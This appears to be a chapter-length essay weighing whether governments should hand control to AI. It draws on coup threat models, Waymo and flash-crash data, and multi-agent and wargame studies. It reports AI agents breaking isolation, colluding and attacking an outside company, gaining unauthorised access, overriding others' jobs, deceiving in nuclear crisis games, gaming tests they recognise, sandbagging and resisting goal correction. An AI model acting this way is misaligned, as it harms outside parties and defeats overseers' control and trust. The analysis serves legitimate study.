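An AI that reliably follows instructions gives great power to whoever issues them. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways in which a small group could use AI to seize a country:

- A head of government could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI that obeys only its leader.
- Insiders could secretly build loyalty to themselves into AI systems, which the army and civil service would then adopt without knowing.
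- A few people at an AI company or in a government could keep the most capable systems for themselves, and use them to plan a coup, break into computer networks or develop weapons.

The plotters would no longer depend on soldiers who might refuse orders, as some did in Moscow in 1991.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the danger of people using AI to seize power to arrive before the danger of AI seizing power for itself, because a takeover is easier with the help of people who already have some power. A later and wiser superintelligence might be unable to put things right, because the people who had seized power would control it.

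Better alignment helps prevent an AI from seizing power for itself. But if alignment only means obedience, it also makes AI a better tool for a coup. Developers could train their systems to refuse to help with coups, but they would have to settle difficult cases in advance. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine an AI that has to obey both the US Constitution and the president. Its developers must decide how likely it should be that a presidential order is unconstitutional before the AI refuses it. The less certainty they require, the more power shifts from the president to the AI and the company that trained it.

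### Rivalry at machine speed

If several countries hand their defence to AI, they could still end up at war even if each system serves its own country faithfully. Suppose one nuclear power is about to complete a missile defence that works. It could then attack without fear of retaliation, so its rival has a reason to strike first, while the rival's missiles can still get through.

Speed makes this worse. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the twentieth century running ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that the president and his advisers would probably have taken a much riskier course if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours. AI could think faster than Kennedy's advisers, but a country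 that waited for human approval might lose to one that didn't. Both countries would therefore be tempted to remove people from the decision.

AI could also make a nuclear war more destructive. If robots build factories that build more robots, the world could produce far larger nuclear arsenals than it has today. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that a full nuclear war with current weapons would cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, but they think such a winter would be much more likely with arsenals many times as large.

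But AI could also make some agreements easier. Countries often cannot make a deal without revealing secrets that would weaken them. Two AI negotiators could exchange those secrets, announce only the final terms and erase everything else. AI could also help verify a ban on biological weapons, which is very hard now. AI's effect on war may therefore depend on whether countries reach such agreements before they build the new weapons.

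*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) calls harms "systemic" when they arise from interactions between several agents and affect all or much of a system. A government could test its own AI for years without discovering how it would interact with another country's AI in a crisis.

### One fault everywhere

AI systems that share a flaw can also fail together without interacting. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) points out that an untested diagnostic model can pose a greater risk when doctors use it on many patients than on one. Governments face the same problem when they rely on a single model, or on several models trained on the same data.

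Suppose that each of 100 governments has an independent 1 per cent chance every year of making a disastrous mistake in economic policy. On average, one government makes such a mistake each year, and the others can lend it money and learn from what it did. More than five make one in the same year only about once in 1,900 years.

Now suppose all 100 countries adopt the same AI. Its chance of an error is half as large, at 0.5 per cent a year, but an error ruins every country at once. The average number of failures falls from one a year to one every two years. But about once in 200 years all 100 countries fail together, and no country is left to help the others.

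The AI has halved the average number of failures, yet many people would reasonably prefer the old arrangement. In the 1840s, much of Ireland's rural poor lived on a single variety of potato, which grew well on bad land but had little resistance to blight. When blight struck, about a million people died in the famine. Growing a wider range of crops might have meant smaller harvests in normal years, but more people would have survived the blight.

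Governments could reduce the danger by using models that different teams built from different data. This would cost more, and the second-best model would make more mistakes in an ordinary year. A finance minister who had to explain those mistakes to voters would be tempted to switch to the best model, even if every other country already used it.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

In 1800, most major powers permitted slavery somewhere in their territory. If a machine had taken over the world's governments that year and preserved their goals, slavery might still be legal.

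Almost any AI would have a reason to protect its goals from change. Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity, but he allows exceptions. An AI might change its goals so that others would trust it to keep a bargain, or because it has a goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. Designers could perhaps use the second exception to build an AI that welcomed correction, but a mistake in that part of the design would be especially hard to fix.

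Obedient AI could also make errors permanent. Dictators and human officials change their minds and eventually die. China, for example, began its market reforms within a few years of Mao Zedong's death. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a regime could store and copy the loyalty of its AI supporters, much as people preserve a constitution or a scripture. Two countries could also use AI to enforce a treaty forever, even if both came to regret it.

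Some permanence is useful, since a ban on engineered plagues would do little good if any government could abandon it. The case for machine rule also depends on permanence, but permanence preserves mistakes too. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the AI starts with a seriously wrong goal. Over the next thousand years, people can expect an average of one bad year if they can correct the goal after ten years, but a hundred if they can never correct it.

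The survival calculation misses this difference, because it counts a civilisation that lives under a cruel and permanent government as having survived.

### Decisions that alignment would leave open

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, and argue that people would have to make several hard decisions before an aligned superintelligence could help. They reject the all-or-nothing view, held by some people who expect superintelligence, that AI will take over if alignment fails and can solve the remaining problems if it succeeds.

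One reason is timing. AI that helps someone design a plague or organise a coup may arrive before AI that can prevent either.

Some agreements are also possible only while nobody knows who will build superintelligence first. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's future resources to a 20 per cent chance of getting all of them, because even a fifth would make a country enormously rich. They could therefore agree in advance to share, but a country that had already built a superintelligence would have much less reason to sign.

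Other decisions are hard because people do not know what they should want. People may have to decide whether to give AI systems rights before anyone knows whether those systems are conscious. If each copy of an AI had a vote, power would go to whichever system copied itself fastest. MacAskill, a moral philosopher, said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that he had "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like. An aligned AI could advise people on such questions, but its developers would first have to decide whose interests it should serve.

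Leaders might also ignore good advice. They already choose many of their advisers for loyalty or shared ideology, and they could choose an AI that flatters them. Acting on good advice could also be slow, since new institutions and treaties can take years to negotiate even with excellent help.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that people can leave many problems for later. Searching for new drugs by hand makes less sense if AI will soon do it much faster, and they see only limited value in preparing for nanotechnology now. They argue convincingly that alignment would not settle everything, but they do not show that the remaining problems are as dangerous as the ones alignment would solve.

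They also expect rapid technological progress to raise the yearly risk of a global catastrophe for many years. This would weaken the case for building superhuman AI quickly, but it counts less against handing over control, because people who kept control would face the new technologies too.

### Does the risk move or shrink?

All these mechanisms produce relocated risk, which is danger that a change shifts to another cause, place, time or group of people instead of removing. The total risk can still change. Smallpox killed about three in ten of the people who caught it, while its vaccine killed roughly one in a million recipients, including some who would never have caught the disease. Vaccination relocated some of the risk but made the total far smaller. Countries stopped routine vaccination after the disease had disappeared, which largely removed the vaccine's risk too.

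To judge whether a handover has failed, we therefore have to compare the dangers before and after it, because a new danger alone is not enough to show failure. Safety standards usually measure risk by combining the likelihood of harm with its severity, and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies that definition to AI. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) also considers detectability, or whether someone can notice an error before it does harm. A handover could also change who bears the harm, whether failures happen together and whether anyone can reverse them.

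The next table compares today's world with one in which most governments have given all five control functions to a few competent AI systems with broadly good goals. The entries are judgements, not measurements.

| Harm | Size | Bearer | Detectability | Correlation | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| War, now | Frequent small wars and some chance of nuclear war | Soldiers, civilians and sometimes leaders | Crises often last days or weeks | Most wars stay regional | Leaders can negotiate a truce |
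| War, after | Fewer miscalculations, but perhaps larger arsenals | People with no say in the decision | Crises may last minutes | A shared flaw could start several wars | People may be unable to stop the fighting |
| Policy error, now | Common and usually moderate | Citizens, and ministers who lose office | Press and opposition expose many errors | Countries try different policies | A new government can change course |
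| Policy error, after | Rarer | Citizens, especially groups the goals leave out | Poor if AI also checks the results | High if countries share a model | Poor if the AI protects its goals |
| Ecological damage, now | Large | Often poor countries and later generations | Often decades late | Local or global | Partial, since extinct species do not return |
| Ecological damage, after | Smaller with firm limits, larger if industry grows without them | Still largely later generations | Better monitoring | Global if the same AI manages industry everywhere | Partial, and worse if people cannot halt production |

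AI would probably help most with ecological damage. As Kaufmann and Wichum explain, such damage often builds up from many decisions, none of which would have caused it alone, so it is hard to hold anyone responsible. An AI that oversaw all the factories around a lake could track their combined pollution and stop it before the lake died.

An AI entrusted with these decisions would also have to limit growth. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if fusion power stations produced half as much power as the Earth receives from the Sun, their heat alone would warm the planet by tens of degrees. An AI with good goals would avoid this if it governed the whole world, but if several AIs served rival countries, each might keep building power stations so that its country didn't fall behind.

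The effect on war is harder to judge. Better forecasts and verification would prevent some wars, but shorter crises and larger arsenals could make the remaining ones worse. Nobody knows which effect would be stronger, and a single nuclear war could outweigh the benefit of preventing many small wars.

Policy errors show most clearly how handing over decisions exchanges one risk for another. In 1930 more than a thousand American economists publicly opposed a bill to raise tariffs. Congress passed it anyway, other countries retaliated and trade shrank. Four years later Congress let the president negotiate lower tariffs. A competent AI would probably never have raised them. But if it gave slightly too little weight to the interests of future generations, it could make thousands of decisions that looked sensible but were all biased against them, and there might be no economist outside the system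 who knew enough to object.

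## What has happened where machines already decide

No society has given machines all five control functions, so the effect of a full handover on war or economic policy is still a matter of judgement. But machines already drive taxis, trade shares and write software without a person approving each decision. In several of these cases, researchers have measured the harm and compared it with the harm done when people decide, or when one machine decides instead of many.

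### Driverless taxis

The best evidence that handing decisions to machines can reduce risk comes from Waymo, an Alphabet subsidiary that runs driverless taxis in several American cities. In 2024 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at the company compared 7.1 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities. Waymo cars were in 0.6 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 2.8 for cars with human drivers, a reduction of about 80 per cent. Their rate of crashes reported to the police was 55 per cent lower, at 2.1 per million miles compared with 4.7.

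A second peer-reviewed study by Waymo's researchers, from 2025, covers 56.7 million miles and divides crashes into 11 types. The largest improvement was in collisions between vehicles at junctions, where the rate of injury crashes was 96 per cent lower than for human drivers.

These results depend heavily on the human baseline. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a national figure of 6.7 million police-reported crashes a year over 3.2 trillion miles, or about 2.1 per million miles. This matches Waymo's police-reported rate in the first study, but it doesn't show that the taxis are no safer than people, because the national figure counts a collision between two cars once, while Waymo's counts each car. The national figure also includes long stretches of quiet rural road.

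Kusano and colleagues used crash records from the areas where the taxis operate. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) explains that they also adjusted for vehicle type, road type and crashes that people never report. The last adjustment is the easiest to dispute, because nobody has a record of those crashes. If the estimate of their number is too high, the taxis look safer than they are.

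Insurance claims are a partial check on the safety of driverless cars. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re found nine property damage claims and two injury claims over 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless cars. At the claim rates of human drivers in the same postal districts, the expected numbers were 78 and 26. Compared with recent human-driven cars with modern driver aids, property damage claims were 86 per cent lower and injury claims 90 per cent lower, so newer equipment explains little of the difference.

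Two injury claims are a small sample, and deaths are even harder to compare. At the 2022 national rate of 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about 2.3 deaths over the 170.7 million miles that Waymo had driven by the end of 2025. If the taxis had the same death rate as human drivers, they would still have had a 10 per cent chance of covering that distance without a death. The evidence that they injure fewer people is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they kill fewer.

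Waymo was also involved in all of these studies. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) uses driverless crash reports from every company that files them with the US regulator. It finds a mix of crash types consistent with Waymo's results for crashes at junctions and crashes involving a single car. It has no mileage data, though, so it cannot show whether driverless cars crash less often overall.

Some failures of driverless cars are new. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. A human driver would probably have realised that someone was under the car. In December 2025 a power cut turned off traffic lights in the same city, and many Waymo taxis stopped in the road, partly because they all sent requests for help to the company's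 staff at once. That month Waymo also recalled the software of more than 3,000 cars after some drove past stopped school buses.

A fault in the software shared by a fleet of self-driving cars can affect every car, but one update can also repair them all, whereas the habits of human drivers can't all be corrected at once.

Driverless taxis seem to have shifted a little of the risk and eliminated much more, while people kept most of the control functions. The software decides how to drive and does the driving. Passengers choose the destination, regulators check the results, and California suspended Cruise's permit within weeks of the accident without needing the software's agreement. The record supports letting machines drive under those conditions, but it provides much less evidence about a system that nobody could suspend.

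### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Trading programs respond largely to each other. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices were already down by about 4 per cent when they suddenly fell another 5 to 6 per cent within minutes, then rebounded almost as quickly. The staff of the two US market regulators reconstructed the episode in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*:

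1. At 2.32 pm a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to make up 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.
2. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and began passing them back and forth. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.
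3. This raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster even though the price was falling.
4. At 2.45 pm an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price of the futures began to recover.
5. Many programs that traded individual shares had stopped because prices had moved so sharply. With few buyers left, some shares kept falling after the futures had begun to recover. Some sold for a cent, while others sold for $100,000.

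By about 3 pm most shares were trading at normal prices again. That evening the exchanges and their regulator agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

The fund company had sold as many contracts in a single day once before in the previous 12 months. Its staff placed some of those orders by hand and used programs that took price and time into account, and the sale took more than five hours. The sale on 6 May took about 20 minutes. The earlier sale is the closest thing to a comparison group, but it is only one case, and the Greek debt crisis had already made traders nervous on the day of the crash. The official account is also incomplete. A British trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to placing large orders that day that he meant to cancel, which pushed prices down.

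The evidence for automation's benefits is better. In 2003 the New York Stock Exchange automated price quotes for some shares before others, so economists could compare shares that had switched with those that had not. Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld (2011), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, found that automation made trading cheaper, especially in large companies' shares. Investors gained a little on ordinary days but became exposed to rare, very fast failures.

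Regulators responded to the crash with automatic pauses in trading for individual shares. On 24 August 2015 there were almost 1,300 of these pauses, which created a new but smaller problem by making it harder to price funds that held the paused shares.

The market could fail without any program malfunctioning or pursuing a bad goal. Each did a narrow job for its owner, and the danger came from how they reacted to each other. Governments that used AI to respond to each other's military moves could face the same problem without the remedies, because a missile strike can't be undone the way an exchange can cancel a trade after the market closes.

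### One agent for everyone, or one each

Experiments with AI agents allow cleaner comparisons because researchers can run the same situation many times. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested what happens when people with different aims send agents to deal with a shared resource. They wrote 77 scenarios in four settings: researchers sharing a limited overnight budget for using AI, patients needing urgent appointments at a full clinic, programmers trying to get their changes accepted before a deadline, and groups ordering meals or booking trips together.

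In one version a single agent, the coordinator, served everyone. In another, each person had a separate agent and the agents could send messages. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5:

| Setting and measure | One agent for everyone | One agent each | One agent each, with the best remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI budget: share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% | Better than one agent for everyone in groups of 4 or 8 |
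| Software changes: share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% | 97% |
| Clinic: urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% | 95% |

In the fourth setting, the coordinator honoured a particular person's request, such as ordering only a side dish, about twice as often as the teams did.

The teams failed for different reasons on different tasks. In the AI budget task, many agents in large groups never did anything. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that acted fell from 66 per cent in groups of 4 to 10 per cent in groups of 16. In the meal and trip tasks, a teammate almost always sent the request to the agent that placed the final order, but that agent often ordered before the message arrived. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages fixed 73 per cent of Opus 5's failed attempts, while trying again fixed 46 per cent.

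Agents built on OpenAI's GPT models and Alibaba's Qwen also cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without consent, about four to seven times per run. Runs in which this happened usually produced more total value. A government that looked only at the total would reward the behaviour, even though the people whose work disappeared might object.

One decision-maker usually did better than many in these results, but this is limited support for a singleton because the coordinator saw everyone's requests and the researchers had already decided how much each job was worth, which rival countries disagree about. The remedies also weaken the argument for a single ruler. When Paliskara and colleagues told the agents in the software setting which changes mattered most, Opus 5 teams without a leader did about as well as teams with one, so a shared ranking of priorities provided much of the benefit of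 a leader.

The experiment had no human teams, so it cannot show whether agents cooperate worse than people. AI models also helped write every scenario and judged whether one agent had consented to another's interference.

Another problem is that copies of the same model tend to make the same choice. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine identical agents could complete up to eight jobs if their requests did not all follow the same pattern. Agents running the model Sol completed 6.0 jobs on average. Giving every agent in a group the same number reduced this to 5.1, but giving each agent a different number raised it to 7.3. The numbers contained no advice, so the different numbers seem to have helped only by making the agents behave differently from each other. They did not help another model, Haiku, whose agents all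 kept making the same request.

### Shared goals and nobody in charge of safety

Agents can also do worse together when they all work for the same side. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked Claude models to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 a patient and discharge cost $500. The program had to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000.

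Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis. Treating 27 of them would cost an average of $1,445 even if the program treated no healthy patients by mistake, so the agents had to choose between saving money and saving lives.

The researchers gave the task either to one agent or to a team of a manager and eight programmers, all running the same model, and repeated each arrangement about 30 times. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model they tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two.

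On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A government could therefore test one copy of a model thoroughly, or even a whole team on one task, and still not know how a team would behave on another task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Programmers working on one part of the program were less likely to test the whole, and less likely to fix it when they found that it would miss sick patients. On average across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. The difference fell to 4 points after the researchers adjusted for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it.

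That is good evidence for the explanation, but not proof. Another Claude model labelled the agents' behaviour, and it was given the outcome of each run, which could have influenced its labels. On the news task, the same behaviours explained much less of the gap.

The researchers tried giving the agents a group chat, having them review each other's work, and telling every programmer to take personal responsibility for safety, but none of these remedies worked reliably. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down what a safe result would require and to give one agent both the job of ensuring it and the power to change anyone's work.

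Human organisations learned similar lessons long ago, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to govern with AI. Some of the danger comes from how people arrange the agents, and people can change that. But the researchers had to choose a standard for safe behaviour. They used the single agent's balance between cost and missed cases, though a hospital running out of money might have preferred the team's.

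### Models as heads of government

Evidence about AI and war comes from simulations, because nobody has let a language model command a nuclear arsenal. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had eight agents running the same model each control an imaginary country. They tested five models this way. All five escalated conflicts at times, often through arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

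A more recent simulation, in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), gave models much more room to plan and deceive. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 crises. On each turn, both leaders announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match it. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the game occasionally replaced a leader's choice with a more aggressive one, and the other side could not tell that it was unintended.

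In every game, at least one leader made nuclear threats. Each model led a country 14 times, counting both sides when it played against itself. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 12 of its 14 cases, Gemini in 11 and GPT-5.2 in 9. None of the models chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when they were losing.

All-out nuclear war happened three times in the simulations. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a slightly less extreme action that left no room for error, and the accident rule escalated it to all-out war.

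Time pressure seemed to make GPT-5.2 much more likely to use tactical nuclear weapons. It used them in one of six cases without a deadline and in all eight cases with one. However, only some stories had deadlines, so something else in those stories could have caused part of the difference.

These alarming results do not show that AI would start more wars than people, because Payne's game had no human players. The models also played leaders with assigned personalities, one of them fond of taking risks, in a contest that somebody had to win. Human players might also be more reckless than real presidents, since they lose nothing by launching a missile in a game. Payne cites one comparison with people, a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues, in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in an imaginary crisis between the United States and China.

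These models are all older than the best ones available now, and developers could train later models to make concessions. Still, the simulations count against the assumption that an AI leader would be calm and cautious by default. Claude's behaviour also shows why intelligence alone would not bring peace, since it took skill and made the crisis more dangerous. Claude built trust by keeping its word when the stakes were low, then often went further than it had announced once nuclear weapons were involved.

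### The July 2026 incident

The most serious real incident so far happened in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills attacked Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how OpenAI would score the test. Some recognised that the attack was outside their task and took part anyway.

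Like OpenAI, Anthropic has had this problem. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The instructions wrongly stated that the models were in a simulation.

The July incident complicates the lesson from the teams that neglected safety. The agents in July divided up work, followed coordinators and sometimes risked failing their own task to help the group. They cooperated well, but for a purpose nobody had given them. Better cooperation between AI systems would therefore make society safer only if the systems also had good goals.

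One incident with no comparison group cannot show how often agents would behave this way in ordinary use. Many had received tasks that were accidentally impossible, which gave them an unusually strong reason to cheat. Still, the incident happened inside a leading AI company, whose staff had intended to keep every agent isolated.

### Safe because it is good, or because it is weak

Developers have to judge whether their models could do much worse. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that the models it had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. As part of the argument, it claimed that the models were unlikely to be good at carrying out harmful plans in secret and very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment that affected everything they did.

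In October, METR's reviewers agreed that the risk was low, but they credited this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to alignment training and safeguards (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

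Good behaviour in a test is hard to interpret when the model may know it is being tested. METR (2026) raised this doubt in March about Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6. In an invented example, 10 out of 100 models have a dangerous aim, and 8 of those 10 notice the test and behave well. All 90 harmless models pass too, so 8 of the 98 models that pass are dangerous. Passing the test therefore lowers the chance that a model is dangerous only from 10 per cent to about 8 per cent.

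Tests of ability can mislead too, since a model could fail on purpose. But a weak model is unlikely to be able to hide its skills consistently across many different tasks.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

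If METR is right, the present safety of these models gives little support to the case for machine rule. That case requires an AI that can predict wars and economic crises better than any person and can restrain governments. Such an AI would be too capable for weakness to keep it safe, so the case for its safety would have to rest on the alignment evidence that METR found inadequate.

### Agreed goals and disputed ones

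Almost everyone agrees that a car should not hit people, and a crash is usually obvious within seconds. People can therefore train driving software, compare it with human drivers and withdraw it if it does badly. The sepsis program had two conflicting goals, so its designers could measure both deaths and costs without learning which balance was right. In foreign policy, people disagree about the goals themselves. Some voters may see a concession that prevents a war as a success and others as a surrender.

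In *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier*, a 2026 opinion article in The Korea Times, the economist Daron Acemoglu asks whose objectives AI should serve when the interests of AI companies' leaders differ from those of workers and people in poorer countries. He blames recent incidents on developers who train models to score well on crude measures, and recommends narrow uses with carefully chosen measures instead.

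Driverless taxis support this advice, but the flash crash shows that a narrow task is not enough. The fund's program had the narrow task of selling 75,000 contracts, and it did what its owner had told it to do. The trouble came from the other programs in the market, and none of their owners was responsible for the market as a whole. A ministry that automated a hundred narrow decisions one by one could create the same kind of problem, even if each program passed its own test.

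Open tasks are also much harder to learn from. Waymo could compare millions of trips with human driving on similar roads, and an error on one trip didn't harm passengers on the others. A country that handed its foreign policy to an AI would have only one history to learn from. If it avoided war for 20 years, nobody could be sure whether the AI had kept the peace or the country had been lucky.

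## What self-direction is worth and how part of it could be kept

Suppose that after those 20 years the country found proof that the AI had kept the peace and that the country's own diplomats would have stumbled into a war. Its people were safer under the AI, but they may still have lost something if governing oneself has a value that good results cannot replace.

### Choosing for oneself

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill made the best-known case for that view in *On Liberty* (1859). He accepted that others could guide a person along a good path and away from harm. But he thought people develop judgement and character only by making choices, much as they develop muscles by using them. He also imagined automatons that could build houses, grow corn, fight battles and try court cases, and thought replacing people with them would be a considerable loss.

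In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill argued that a perfect despot of "superhuman mental activity" would manage everything for a passive people, whose minds would waste away because nothing depended on their opinions.

Mill's argument still depends on results, because he counted the development of people's minds as one of them. If AI ran the government but people kept using their judgement at work, in their families and in local clubs, they might avoid much of the loss of mental development he feared.

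A stronger view is that it matters who makes a decision, even if nobody's abilities suffer. A chess player who secretly takes every move from a computer wins more games, but few people would congratulate them. Who decides also seems to matter in choosing a career or a husband. It matters much less in water treatment, since nearly everyone would rather have clean water than a say in how to clean it. National politics falls in between. In a country of 50 million voters, one vote almost never changes the result, so a person who loses it loses very little control. But the voters together do decide, and a country that could no longer change its own laws on divorce or immigration would lose a good deal.

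Mill made exceptions for children and for societies he considered backward. He thought a despot could rule such societies for their own improvement. A supporter of machine rule could reply that everyone is a child compared with a superintelligence. But the exception has a bad record. Mill worked for 35 years for the East India Company, which governed much of India and profited from deciding that Indians were not ready to govern themselves. Children also grow up and take charge of their own lives, which people under a permanent AI government never would.

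### Why knowing better is not enough

The American philosopher David Estlund's argument against rule by experts does not depend on how much self-rule is worth. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do, but denies that this gives them a right to rule. His answer to them is, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know that a patient should stop smoking, but that doesn't entitle the doctor to break into the patient's house and take the cigarettes.

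Estlund argues that a government may force people to obey only if it can justify its power in terms acceptable to every reasonable point of view. Rule by the wise fails this test because reasonable people disagree about who is wise. The same objection would apply to rule by AI, even if the AI scored better than humans on tests of good government. People who care most about economic growth and people who care most about religious tradition would set different tests, and each group could reasonably reject rule by the top scorer on the other's test.

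His theory does leave some room for machine rule in an emergency. He imagines a flight attendant who, after a plane crash, orders a passenger to help with the injured. The passenger has a duty to obey, even without having agreed to, because refusing would be wrong. If humanity were in similar danger and only an AI could organise the rescue, people might have a duty to obey it. But the flight attendant's authority ends when the ambulances arrive, so the example supports temporary power at most.

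The Irish legal philosopher John Danaher extended Estlund's argument in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) to government in which algorithms make or heavily shape public decisions. Danaher argues that algocracy threatens the legitimacy of those decisions, because legitimacy requires that the people affected can take part in them and understand the reasons for them.

He separates secrecy from a deeper kind of opacity. In 2013 a Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after seeing a computer program's assessment that he was likely to reoffend. The company that sold the program kept its formula secret, so Loomis could not challenge how it had weighed the facts, and the state's supreme court upheld the sentence. A legislature could end this secrecy by making companies publish their formulas, but publication would not help much if the formula had a billion terms.

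Danaher considers two remedies. People could resist algocracy by limiting the use of algorithms, but they would give up the benefits too. They could also try to keep up by using better tools for explaining decisions or by enhancing their own minds, but Danaher doubts that this would be enough. A superintelligence might explain its decisions more clearly than any minister does now, but people who could not follow the decisions themselves would struggle to tell whether a clear and convincing explanation gave the real reasons.

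### Experts, free choice and survival

One reply is that people already live under decisions they cannot follow. Few borrowers could explain how the Bank of England's committee sets interest rates. But other economists can, and they criticise its decisions in public, and the government can replace members when their terms end. Ordinary deference to experts is therefore a good precedent for letting AI choose the means, but not for letting it govern when nobody can check or replace it.

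Supporters can also say that a free choice to delegate is itself self-direction. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus orders his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas, so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. He directs his own life by temporarily giving up control of it. But Mill thought nobody could validly sell themselves into slavery, because the sale would destroy the freedom that was the reason for respecting their choices. A vote for permanent machine rule looks more like selling oneself into slavery than like Odysseus's temporary loss of control.

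The strongest reply is that autonomy is worth little to people who are dead. In the earlier example, a successful handover cut the yearly chance of civilisation ending from 0.2 per cent to 0.02 per cent. For someone with 40 years left to live, the chance of it ending in their lifetime falls from 7.7 per cent to 0.8 per cent. Many people would give up a great deal of political control for that. If the yearly chance were already only 0.02 per cent, the gain would be less than one percentage point, and fewer people would accept the exchange. Countries have accepted far greater risks to their citizens when fighting wars of independence.

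Reasonable people will disagree about how much loss of life self-rule is worth. Pointing to the deaths that self-rule allows does not settle the question, because any dictator who slightly lowered the murder rate could use the same argument to justify his rule.

### Consent for people not yet born

Even if everyone alive voted for the handover, their vote would also bind people born later. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that the earth belongs to the living. He calculated from mortality tables that most of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in about 19 years, and concluded that every law and constitution should expire after that time. Goertzel's AI Nanny could rule for 200 years, more than ten times as long.

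Madison answered that some acts, such as winning a war or improving the land, benefit later generations, who can fairly share the cost. Protection from extinction would be a benefit of this kind. But Madison was defending laws that later generations could repeal, and a permanent handover would take that power away.

People born afterwards could not consent just by staying, either. In *Of the Original Contract* (1748), David Hume compared that idea to claiming that a man carried onto a ship in his sleep accepts the captain's authority by staying aboard, although he would drown if he left. People under a world government would have no other country to move to. They might sincerely approve of the AI, but if it had run their schools and chosen their news, their approval would be weak evidence that it governed well.

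Keeping human control binds later generations too. If people insist on governing themselves and then destroy civilisation, their descendants get no say. Later generations' lack of consent is therefore an objection both to keeping control and to handing it to AI, and a reason to look for arrangements that reduce the danger while leaving the decision open.

### Handing over some of the control functions

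Those arrangements differ in which of the five control functions people keep:

| Arrangement | What people keep | Main dangers that remain |
|---|---|---|
| AI advises | All five functions | Wars and failed cooperation that people see coming; reliance on the adviser |
| AI pursues goals that people set | Setting goals, checking results, overriding | Badly written goals; cruel or reckless leaders; rivalry between countries |
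| AI governs until people withdraw its mandate | Overriding | Lost skills; an AI that resists dismissal |
| AI acts on what people would want if better informed | Perhaps a single veto at the start | Mistakes about those wishes that nobody can detect |

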